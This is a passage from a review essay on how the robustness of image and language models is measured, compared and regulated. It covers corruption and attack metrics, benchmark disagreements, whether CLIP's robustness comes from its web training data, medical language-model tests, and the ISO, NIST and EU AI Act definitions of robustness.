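Y is better than X under the original method but worse under the other. Dividing by AlexNet's error at each severity gives more weight to mild corruptions, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on them.

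The same review writes effective robustness as $\text{acc}_2-\beta\cdot\text{acc}_1$, where $\beta$ is a coefficient. In the original definition, $\beta$ is a function that turns clean accuracy into expected accuracy on shifted pictures. On the invented line used earlier, an ordinary network with 75% clean accuracy scores 62% on shifted pictures, and a coefficient of 0.826 gives the same result. But for an ordinary network with 90% clean accuracy, the coefficient predicts 74.4% and the line predicts 81.4%. With the coefficient, this network would get 7 points of effective robustness just for having high clean accuracy, which the measure was meant to prevent. Drenkow and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a log-linear fit, so the multiplication is probably a notation error, and it doesn't affect their counts of studies.

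Other changes are deliberate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the name mCE but leaves out the AlexNet baseline and reports a plain error rate. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of about 77% by the original definition and an error rate of about 58%, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest a large improvement. The paper also defines "adversarial accuracy" under white-box attacks as the share of attacked pictures that the network gets wrong, but its results evidently give the share the network gets right. An undefended network scores 0.0 under the strongest attacks, which by the written definition would mean the attacks never worked.

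*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes its ImageNet-C robustness score as one minus mean corruption error (mCE) and gives ResNet-50 a score of 41.4. With an mCE of 76.7%, the score would be 23.3. Mintun and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 classified 41.9% of the same kind of images correctly, so the RobustART score is probably plain accuracy too.

### Severity has no common unit

Even with agreed formulas, a tester has to decide how much fog is as severe as a given attack. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) number the degrees of a shift but consider only one type of shift at a time, so any numbers that keep the order will do. Degree 4 of noise is stronger than degree 3 of noise, but it isn't necessarily as severe as degree 4 of rotation.

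Distance between images doesn't provide a common unit, since many ordinary corruptions far exceed the usual attack limits. Testers could instead match changes by the harm they do to a reference network. For example, they could strengthen a brightness change until AlexNet made as many errors under it as under impulse noise. But a network trained on noise would still make fewer errors on the noise than on the brightness change. The severity of a change would therefore depend on the choice of network, even though the scale is meant to compare networks.

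Li and colleagues' experiments show that one cannot safely pick a single degree even within one type of shift. They added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels, raising the standard deviation by 0.08 each time, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained small networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed for new domains. For each method they then took the three networks, out of 20, that did best at level 4. Their average accuracies, in per cent, include these:

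| Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |

CAD scored slightly higher than Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points lower at level 6. Selection partly explains the drops, since a network picked for its score at one level tends to score worse at any other, but it can't explain all of a 30-point fall from one level to the next. The ranking also depended on network size. With ResNet-50, ordinary training scored 84.0% at level 5 and Mixup 49.2%.

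Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one either. Adding very noisy digits to the clean training data also helped with milder noise, but adding the most strongly rotated digits could make a network worse at slight rotations than one trained only on upright digits. For photographs altered to simulate low light, training on moderate darkness made networks more robust to milder darkness, but training on extreme darkness lowered accuracy even on the clean photographs.

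Much of this work uses digits and small pictures, where the effects may be larger than in practice, but the same problem occurs in attacks on ImageNet networks. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DeiT transformers withstood PGD better than ResNeXt networks at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5/255, but worse at 2/255. A combined score that included only one of these limits would favour the design that did better at that limit.

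### Benchmarks that test several kinds at once

Most joint evaluations do not give a single score. Guo and colleagues report 23 metrics side by side, not all of which measure a network's robustness. Some describe the test pictures, for example how visible an attack's changes are, or how much of each network unit's activation range the pictures cover. Others measure how a defence changes the network's answers to clean pictures, or how much a picture can be altered before its label changes.

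The metrics can disagree sharply. One metric estimates the distance to the decision boundary by moving pictures in random directions. On ImageNet, this distance was 35.2 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 18.1 for an adversarially trained one, which makes the undefended network look about twice as robust. But under $L_\infty$ PGD attacks, the undefended network classified 0.0% of pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 5.5%. Robustness in random directions is a poor guide to robustness against attacks, as the experiments on noise also showed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend this distance for judging robustness to random noise, and advise researchers to choose metrics by purpose. This is sensible advice, but it gives a buyer with 23 numbers no rule for what to do when two relevant ones conflict.

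RobustART uses fewer measures but covers many more networks. Tang and colleagues trained 49 existing designs under matched settings and sampled over 1,200 further networks by automated search. They tested the networks against attacks, "natural noise" (ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and two sets of difficult photographs) and "system noise", which arises when software decodes or resizes a picture slightly differently from the software used in training. Each kind of test has its own metric. RobustART combines results only across attacks, where a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them.

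These were the leading designs:

| Test | Best | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 |
| AutoAttack | ViTAE-S | ViT-B/32 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 |
| System noise | EfficientNet-B4 | DenseNet-201 |

None of the five best networks under AutoAttack is among the five best on ImageNet-C. Convolutional networks did better than transformers on corruptions and system noise but worse under attack, so the best network overall would depend on how much weight attacks received.

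Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, present ARES-Bench, which tests 55 ImageNet networks on three ordinary test sets, seven shifted ones and a range of attacks. They object to measuring accuracy at only one attack size or corruption severity, so they plot it across a range of each. They argue that two earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks because they used different attack limits. Tang and colleagues attribute such contradictions to unequal training and too narrow a choice of tests. Both explanations are plausible, and RobustART's own results reverse between two attack limits, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation.

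The two benchmarks also give different impressions of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found that, for a given design, it lowered accuracy on most of the shifted sets. Tang and colleagues found that it helped transformers against every kind of noise tested. For one transformer, training on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures raised the ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 42.3 and clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0%. With a better basic training recipe, adversarial training still raised the ImageNet-C score, from 41.5 to 48.5, but slightly lowered clean accuracy and a score for detecting unfamiliar objects.

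Both the training methods and the test sets differ. ARES-Bench includes sketches, renditions and unusual viewpoints, while RobustART relies more on corruptions, so an average score on either benchmark depends partly on which datasets it includes. Researchers also categorize the datasets differently. ARES-Bench counts ImageNetV2 as ordinary test data, although Taori and colleagues treat it as a natural shift. Under natural robustness, it also lists a set of viewpoints that were found with an attack method and are meant to mislead models.

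CANARY, a platform that Sun, Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, produces a combined score. It merges 26 metrics using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates candidates' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. This avoids setting every weight by hand. But in its usual form, the method assumes that all the questions measure a single ability. That may be a fair approximation for CANARY, which tests only attacks. It would be much harder to defend for a score that also covered corruptions such as fog and distribution shifts such as foreign signs, because training that improves robustness to one can reduce robustness to another.

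### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) use one formula for both attacks and new domains, and it needs no correct labels. They require that a robustness metric not rise when a stronger shift changes the model's response more, and that it measure the response to the shift separately from how well the model does its task. Accuracy does not meet the second requirement, because a network can score badly on snowy pictures simply because it is poor at reading signs.

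Their measure, posterior agreement, compares the network's output for each picture $x_i$ with its output for a shifted version $x'_i$. In simplified notation, and without constants, it is

$$\text{PA}=\max_{\beta\ge 0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_\beta(k\mid x_i)\,p_\beta(k\mid x'_i)\Big),\qquad p_\beta(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta y_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta y_j(x)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures, $K$ the number of labels and $y_k(x)$ the network's score for label $k$. The inner sum is the probability that two labels match when one is drawn at random from each of the two outputs. The number $\beta$ sets how confident the outputs are. At $\beta=0$ all labels are equally likely, and a large $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the top label. High confidence raises the measure where the two outputs agree and lowers it sharply where they conflict, so the best $\beta$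 depends on how often they conflict. In this form the measure lies between $\ln(1/K)$ and 0, where 0 means perfect agreement.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores "Stop" 2 points above "Speed Limit 45" on each of ten clean pictures. Snow leaves this gap unchanged on nine pictures and reverses it on the tenth, where "Speed Limit 45" scores 2 points above "Stop".

1. Let $s$ be the probability of agreement on each of the nine unchanged pictures. On the reversed one it is then $1-s$.
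2. The average to maximise is $0.9\ln s+0.1\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s=0.9$.
3. The posterior agreement is $0.9\ln0.9+0.1\ln0.1\approx-0.33$.

Suppose instead that snow puts "Speed Limit 45" only 0.2 points ahead on the tenth picture. Nine of the ten labels still don't change, but the posterior agreement improves to about −0.11. A count of changed labels can't distinguish the two networks. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100, which can disable a PGD attack, doesn't affect the posterior agreement because $\beta$ adjusts for it.

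Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on attacks and on domain generalisation, varying the type of shift, its size and the share of pictures affected. They compared it with the attack failure rate in the attack tests, and also used it to choose among trained models. They report that it distinguished models better than accuracy-based metrics did. The finer differences are useful if they predict something, such as which network will fail first as the shift grows. A measure that uses confidence will nearly always separate networks more finely than one that counts correct labels, so separation alone is weak evidence that the measure is right.

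The score doesn't require correct labels, which is an advantage when labelling is expensive. But, as with local robustness, a classifier that outputs "Stop" for every picture gets a perfect score. Carvalho and colleagues' second requirement makes this unavoidable, so a buyer needs two numbers, this score and clean accuracy.

The formula also needs matched pairs of pictures. Simulated snow, attacks, and the artificial German and Austrian signs supply them, but a new collection of street photographs does not, so the tester has to match its pictures to the old ones by some rule. For attacks, the result depends on when the attack stops. Stopping as soon as the label changes leaves a narrow gap, as in the −0.11 case, while continuing can produce the −0.33 case. The network would look more robust against the attack that stops early, although both make it mislabel the same picture.

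*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* offers a common way to measure a network's response to different changes, but it doesn't make the changes themselves comparable. If a network scores −0.2 in light snow and −0.3 under an attack of 8/255, we can't conclude that it handles snow better, because it might have scored −0.4 in heavier snow. Blanchet and colleagues' stability measure puts two kinds of change on one scale, but the tester must first choose how much weight to give each.

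### One number or a profile

A single number is useful because a buyer has to choose one network, and so must weigh the tests against each other even if nobody writes the weights down. Fixing the weights in advance also lets researchers see whether a new method is better overall or has only moved errors from one test to another.

A camera's owner can weight corruptions by how often they occur in the local weather, but attacks don't have a fixed frequency. If network A fails whenever somebody attacks it, attackers have more reason to try, and attacks may soon exceed the 15% limit below which A was the best choice. An average over both corruptions and attacks therefore needs a forecast of how people will react to the network's weaknesses.

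A profile, which reports each score separately, avoids that forecast and keeps the information that an average loses. Readers can still compute an average from it. Croce and colleagues treat $L_\infty$ attacks, $L_2$ attacks and common corruptions as distinct tasks on RobustBench. A profile is the better default for published results because robustness to one change predicts little about robustness to another. It should give each score with its formula and the size of the change, preferably as a curve, since rankings can reverse between neighbouring levels.

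A buyer can then set a minimum score for each test instead of trading one score against another. A carmaker that requires 70% on clean pictures, 55% on corrupted ones and 40% under attack would accept only B. If it required 57% on corrupted pictures, none of the three networks would pass, and the carmaker would have to decide whether two more points on that test are worth losing most of the protection against attacks.

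## What counts as a shift for models trained on web data?

A tester has to know what the training data were to say that test data have shifted. This is easy for a network trained on German street signs. But large image models learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, which probably include snowy signs, Austrian signs and signs with stickers, and language models learn from much of the public text on the web. The condition $P^{tr}(X)\neq P^{te}(X)$ is still meaningful for such a model, but outsiders usually can't check it, and even the model's makers may struggle to say whether a given picture is unlike everything in the data.

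### Where CLIP's robustness came from

The dispute began with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training moves the lists for a picture and its caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the label whose caption has the list closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

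*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and under natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points and CLIP lost 6. The paper did not establish whether the improvement came from the large and varied training data, the captions or the zero-shot method.

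Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. Taori and colleagues' experiments had already ruled out the size of the training set. To test whether the captions were the cause, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained CLIP models on the pictures with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with class labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP.

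Fang and colleagues also removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP does show extra robustness. They trained a network first on the pictures alone, then with labels that a simple text search had found in the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, so its effective robustness was similar. Rewording the class captions in over a hundred ways gave no real gain, and neither did applying CLIP's type of training loss to ImageNet. The remaining explanation was the choice of training pictures, but a varied collection could help either because it teaches a network more general features or because it contains pictures like those in the test.

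### Sketches in the training set

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for test pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contained near copies of 0.04% of them. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near copies in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with no close match.

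They then removed 8.3 million of about 200 million training pictures, taking out every one that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% when trained on the full set. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same clean accuracy would score about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's lead.

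The method has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. It removes a sketch of a dog if the test has a similar one, but sketches of other things stay in. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went back and found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned training set still consisted of renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from photographs and used it to build training sets of 57 million pictures each. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, on test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind:

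| Training pictures | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The strict filter had also removed collages, pictures of text and many ordinary photographs, any of which might have helped, but swapping in renditions alone restored the lost accuracy (middle row).

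Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data creates an illusion of generalisation to new domains. The evidence is strong for renditions but weaker for natural shifts in general, because on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained only on photographs kept all the effective robustness of those trained on the full mixture. These test sets also consist of photographs, so the domain wasn't new to the models, but it wasn't new to the networks trained on ImageNet either, and they did worse. Training on varied photographs seems to help with other photographs and much less with drawings.

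### Effective robustness with two clean accuracies

Effective robustness is measured relative to clean accuracy, but ImageNet isn't clean data in the original sense for a model trained on web pictures, because the model never trained on that distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that the result can depend on which test set counts as clean. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet, but when they predicted it from accuracy on YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust.

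Their remedy is to use both accuracies. With $x$ for accuracy on one training distribution and $y$ for accuracy on the other, the expected accuracy $\beta$ on shifted data satisfies

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b,$$

and effective robustness is the actual accuracy minus $\beta(x,y)$. The weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting a plane to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets.

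Two hypothetical models both score 63.4% on shifted pictures. Model I, trained on ImageNet, scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on web pictures. Model W, trained on web pictures, scores 50% on ImageNet and 75% on web pictures. If models like model I follow the line $\text{logit}\,\beta=\text{logit}(x)-0.55$, the line predicts 36.6% for a model that scores 50% on ImageNet, so model W seems to have 27 points of effective robustness. Model I seems to have the same 27 points if it is judged by its score on web pictures and the matching line for models like model W. A plane that uses the logits of both scores, with both weights at 0.5 and $b=0$, predicts 63.4% for each model, so neither has any effective robustness relative to the plane.

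Real models behaved similarly. For those trained on 15 million LAION images, average effective robustness over four shifted sets fell from 6.0 points to 0.0. On ImageNet-R, the fit explained 98% of the variation between models, up from 22%. Larger published CLIP models, which were not used in the fit, fell from an average of 22.6 points to 1.3, though they still had 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), which keeps ImageNet accuracy as the only baseline, describes most of these models as "without doubt significantly more robust". The disagreement is largely about what to hold constant. LAION contains many renditions, so the ability to recognize drawings probably raises a model's LAION accuracy. Shi and colleagues include that accuracy in their baseline, which therefore already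 predicts the model's success on ImageNet-R. Their comparison is the right one for a researcher who wants to know whether a training method adds anything beyond its data, but CLIP is still the better choice for someone who has to classify drawings.

The new measure also needs a test set from each training distribution, so the two-accuracy version can't be computed properly for models whose training data is private. OpenAI, for example, has not released CLIP's training data, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's own check for overlap with the tests.

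### Corruptions meant to be new

Corruption benchmarks have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues built LAION-C because they easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures like those of ImageNet-C in LAION. They wanted corruptions that hardly ever occur on the web, and settled on six:

- **Mosaic:** other pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the original.
- **Glitched:** strips of the picture shift sideways and the colour channels come apart.
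- **Vertical lines:** short bent lines redraw the picture.
- **Geometric shapes:** hundreds of squares, circles and stars cover it.
- **Stickers:** small patches of other pictures cover it.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.

Each has five intensities. The pictures fall into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the test too. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class, which gave 11,400 answers. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, where guessing would score about 6:

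| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

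Each student saw only two of the six corruptions, so the "best person" is a composite of several people. EVA-G beats this composite overall, but its lead comes from the shape, sticker and checkerboard corruptions. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models identify the class from the bits of background still visible. A model that recognises a boat by the water around it may do well on this test but badly on a boat in a car park.

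Models and people also failed on different pictures, as measured by error consistency, $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$. Here $p_o$ is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of pictures by chance, so agreement on 70% gives $\kappa=0.18/0.48\approx0.38$. The error consistency between models and people ranged from roughly 0.15 to 0.45.

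LAION-C's corruptions seem more novel than ImageNet-C's. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed from a network's internal features, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. Models' low scores on LAION-C are weaker evidence of novelty, because the designers raised the top intensities until people or a vision transformer could only guess. ImageNet-C still has some use, since it ranks models similarly. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, which means they order 83% of model pairs the same way if there are no ties.

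The claim that web data cover the old corruptions is uncertain. In experiments on degrees of shift, Li and colleagues (a different team) retrained only the last layer of CLIP on clean handwritten digits. On clean digits, it matched a network trained on them from scratch, but with a ResNet-50 design it fell more than 40 points behind at the mildest of ten noise levels. On rotated digits, it was slightly worse at small angles and much better at steep ones. They guess that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training data, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for LAION-C. Perhaps the web has many noisy photographs but few noisy digits. Nobody has counted how often either appears in the training data, and nobody outside OpenAI can do so for its model.

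### Changing a question without changing its answer

Testers of language models have to decide which changes to the input text should not change the answer. Suppose the question is whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can also take ibuprofen. The usual advice is to avoid ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | "Can a pateint on warfarin take ibuprofin?" |
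| Rewording | "Is ibuprofen safe for someone on warfarin?" |
| Format | The same question with four answers to choose from |
| New domain | The same facts in a nurse's shorthand instead of exam prose |
| Misleading context | "A colleague says ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. What dose?" |

A small norm limit on changes to an image more or less guarantees that the correct label stays the same, but limiting the number of changed letters in a text does not. Changing "mg" to "mcg" adds one letter and divides a dose by 1,000, while a complete rewording can leave the correct answer unchanged. Testers therefore have to check the meaning. They can restrict the test to changes that are safe by construction, such as reordering the answer options, but these cover little of what users do. People can compare the two versions, but this is slow and, in medicine, requires expertise. Another language model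 can judge whether each version implies the other, but it may misinterpret the same wording as the model under test.

Scoring is also hard when the answer is a paragraph. "Avoid it unless your doctor is monitoring you" and "No" may both deserve full marks. A human or machine grader can compare the answer with a reference or check it for required points, such as the bleeding risk. The tester can then report the share of questions answered acceptably in every version. This is the closest measure to robust accuracy, though it covers only the versions somebody wrote. The tester should also repeat the unchanged question, because many systems choose their words partly at random. If 5% of verdicts change when the same question is repeated, a 7% change after rewording is little evidence of fragility.

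Memorised questions can also make a model look sensitive to wording, a problem similar to CLIP's copied sketches. If a model has memorised 20% of an exam and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 76% on the original and 70% on a reworded version that no longer triggers the memorised answers. The six-point drop is better explained by memorisation inflating the original score than by sensitivity to wording.

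### Robustness tests for medical language models

Many tests go beyond such harmless changes. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed studies from January 2023 to September 2025. They screened 5,331 records and kept 33 studies, 27 of them from 2025. Sixteen used misleading prompts, which put confusing, incomplete or contradictory information into a believable case. Thirteen used adversarial prompts, written to exploit a weakness in the model. A few varied the clinical context or deleted parts of the prompt.

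Two physicians judged whether each test resembled something a clinician could plausibly ask in routine work. Only 11 of the 33 studies passed. According to the review's table, 8 of the 16 studies with misleading prompts passed, but only 1 of the 13 with adversarial prompts did. Studies most often failed because they involved deceptive intent that wouldn't arise in real clinical exchanges. Others failed because they changed a patient's basic attributes or followed a procedure that no clinic uses.

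These judgements are debatable. The physicians rejected a study of whether small talk distracts ChatGPT from medical questions, although patients and doctors do make small talk. A test can also be useful without being realistic. Changing only a patient's sex, in a case where it is medically irrelevant, doesn't resemble anything that happens in a clinic, but it isolates one cause, as Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires. Chang and colleagues have a stronger case if the question is how often a model will fail in daily use, because a failure rate on contrived prompts doesn't estimate that.

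Seventeen of the studies used open questions. The table lists experts as helping to assess the answers in 11 of these, so readers have to trust some other grader for the remaining six.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to evaluate. An attacker who wants forbidden output does not need to preserve the meaning of an original question, so there may be no clean input to measure distance from. There is also no short list of wrong labels, so someone has to judge whether a reply counts as a success. Testers can report how often a stated set of attempts worked, but they have no bound like $\epsilon$ within which to search for the worst case or prove that no attack succeeds.

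### Do attacks, corruptions and shifts remain separate?

One reason to keep the three categories is that large models still do well on one and badly on another. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP did better than standard ImageNet models under natural shifts but generally not on the paper's other tests, a difference that a single category would have hidden. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* also treats the three separately for such models. Chang and colleagues apply the old distinction between accident and intent to text by separating misleading prompts from adversarial ones.

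The boundary between a corruption and a shift was never firm, and training on web data blurs it further. The LAION-C paper calls its corruptions a covariate shift, and chose them for being rare in the training data rather than for resembling camera faults. If rarity makes an input hard, it might be better to sort inputs by how often similar ones appear in the training data. Some failures also fit none of the categories well. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 failure cases in CLIP models, some due to words that appear inside the picture and others to class names with two meanings, such as "crane", where the picture can be ordinary and the label is at fault. More familiar failures also need finer sorting. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that dividing pictures into easy and hard backgrounds mixes up background with viewpoint, scale and pose.

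The categories work best as descriptions of how a tester chose the inputs, because such descriptions don't require access to the training data. They don't show whether an input is new to the model, which the public can't determine for most commercial models. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by using material made after training ended. A new photograph of an Austrian truck sign can't have been in the training set, although many similar ones may have been.

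## Can standards and law set one requirement?

A buyer can set a minimum score for each test, but a regulator has to write rules that fit both software that reads radiographs and software that sorts job applications. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have already tried to define robustness this broadly. They call an AI system robust if it keeps performing as well as usual "under any circumstances".

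This definition can't be tested literally. No classifier can read a street sign through a lens cap, so one black image is enough to show that no useful system meets the definition. Passing any number of tests couldn't confirm that a system meets it either, because the possible circumstances are endless. The definition becomes testable only when someone specifies the circumstances and the acceptable loss of performance, as Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires.

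### What the 24029 series asks of a maker

ISO and the IEC address this in their 24029 series on neural network robustness. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives background on existing methods. CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023) is the European edition. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the closest to the tests most researchers run. ISO (2025) dated its full draft 8 December 2025. ISO members finished voting on 28 April 2026, and in June ISO still listed the standard as under development.

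The draft of Part 3 keeps the phrase "under any circumstances" but divides the goal into in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the maker's intended use, and out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns conditions outside it. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and borrowed English words test its in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests its out-of-distribution robustness. For a system that reads German road signs, snow on a German road is in-domain, but Austrian signs are not. A maker who tests the recogniser on Austrian speech isn't promising that it works in Austria, but users can learn from the result what to expect there.

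A change in the mix of familiar inputs also counts as distribution shift. Suppose a speech recogniser correctly recognises 85% of what men say and 95% of what women say. Its overall accuracy is 90% if half of its users are men, but 87% if 80% of them are men.

For tests based on a drop in performance, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The maker describes the intended domain and the changes that the system should withstand, and justifies the choice.
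2. The maker sets a threshold for the acceptable drop before testing.
3. Testers measure performance with and without each change, separately where possible, and then under meaningful combinations.
4. The system counts as robust to a change if the drop is smaller than the threshold.
5. Once the system is in use, the maker regularly collects new data and tests it against the same thresholds.

An auditor can check all of this, including whether the maker set the threshold before the test. But ISO gives no numbers, because the right threshold depends on the task and the context. As a result, the same network could pass under one maker's threshold and fail under another's. The draft also lets makers wait until development to choose the threshold and base it on a first measurement of the network's performance.

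The part on attacks, only two sentences long, recommends measuring the error rate under changes of a fixed maximum size. It suggests the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method or the multi-step PGD, among others. The ten-class experiment in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* showed that a network can look fairly robust to single-step attacks and fail almost completely against multi-step ones, so the choice of attack could decide whether a network passes.

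Another suggested measure is the entropy of a model's outputs, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one label. ISO treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. But multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 lowers the entropy without changing any labels, and it can also disable a PGD attack. The sign classifier also stayed confident in heavy snow while its accuracy fell, which is another reason not to rely on this measure.

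### Where the standards disagree

ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, treats robustness as one part of reliability, alongside availability and fault tolerance. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, and a 2021 draft of the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 treat reliability as one part of robustness. Suppose a hospital's radiograph software keeps crashing on ordinary images. Under the quality model, this is an availability problem and the software may still be robust, but under the older report it could count as a lack of robustness. The difference wouldn't change how anyone measures accuracy in snow, but it could matter in a contract that demands "robust" software.

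The standards also differ on distribution shift, which affects what a maker has to test. DIN SPEC 92001-2, the 2020 German specification from which Wang and colleagues took the terms adversarial and corruption robustness, puts dataset shift under corruption robustness. That category therefore includes both snow and foreign signs.

The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the American standards agency, instead covers only deliberate attacks. It classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they happen. It therefore includes some attacks that don't change the test image, such as planting false examples in the training data, but excludes natural changes such as snow in an image or data from a new country.

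Here is how these documents would treat a sign reader that its maker intends for Germany:

| Document | Snow | Sticker | Austrian signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | Corruption robustness | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness |
| Draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 | In-domain robustness | In-domain robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Not covered | Attack | Not covered |

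The sticker fits the ISO category only loosely, because the draft describes adversarial examples as slight changes. The draft also treats distribution shift inconsistently. It classifies differently distributed data as out-of-distribution, but defines robustness to distribution shift in the part on in-domain robustness.

A maker could test a network only on snow and truthfully report good "corruption robustness" in the German sense, even if the network fails on foreign signs. The maker could also report good "in-domain robustness" from the snow test alone, although training on corruptions gave almost no protection against attacks in Laugros and colleagues' experiments. A certificate should therefore name the changes the testers made, whichever category it uses.

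### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in healthcare, education, recruitment and law enforcement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

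Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't define robustness or set a metric or threshold for it. Instead, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring it. Makers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare robustness. If a radiograph reader is 94% accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 80% accurate elsewhere, its maker could arguably comply by reporting only the 94%. Requiring makers to report accuracy under named changes in the data would be more useful to hospitals, and lawmakers wouldn't have to choose a threshold.

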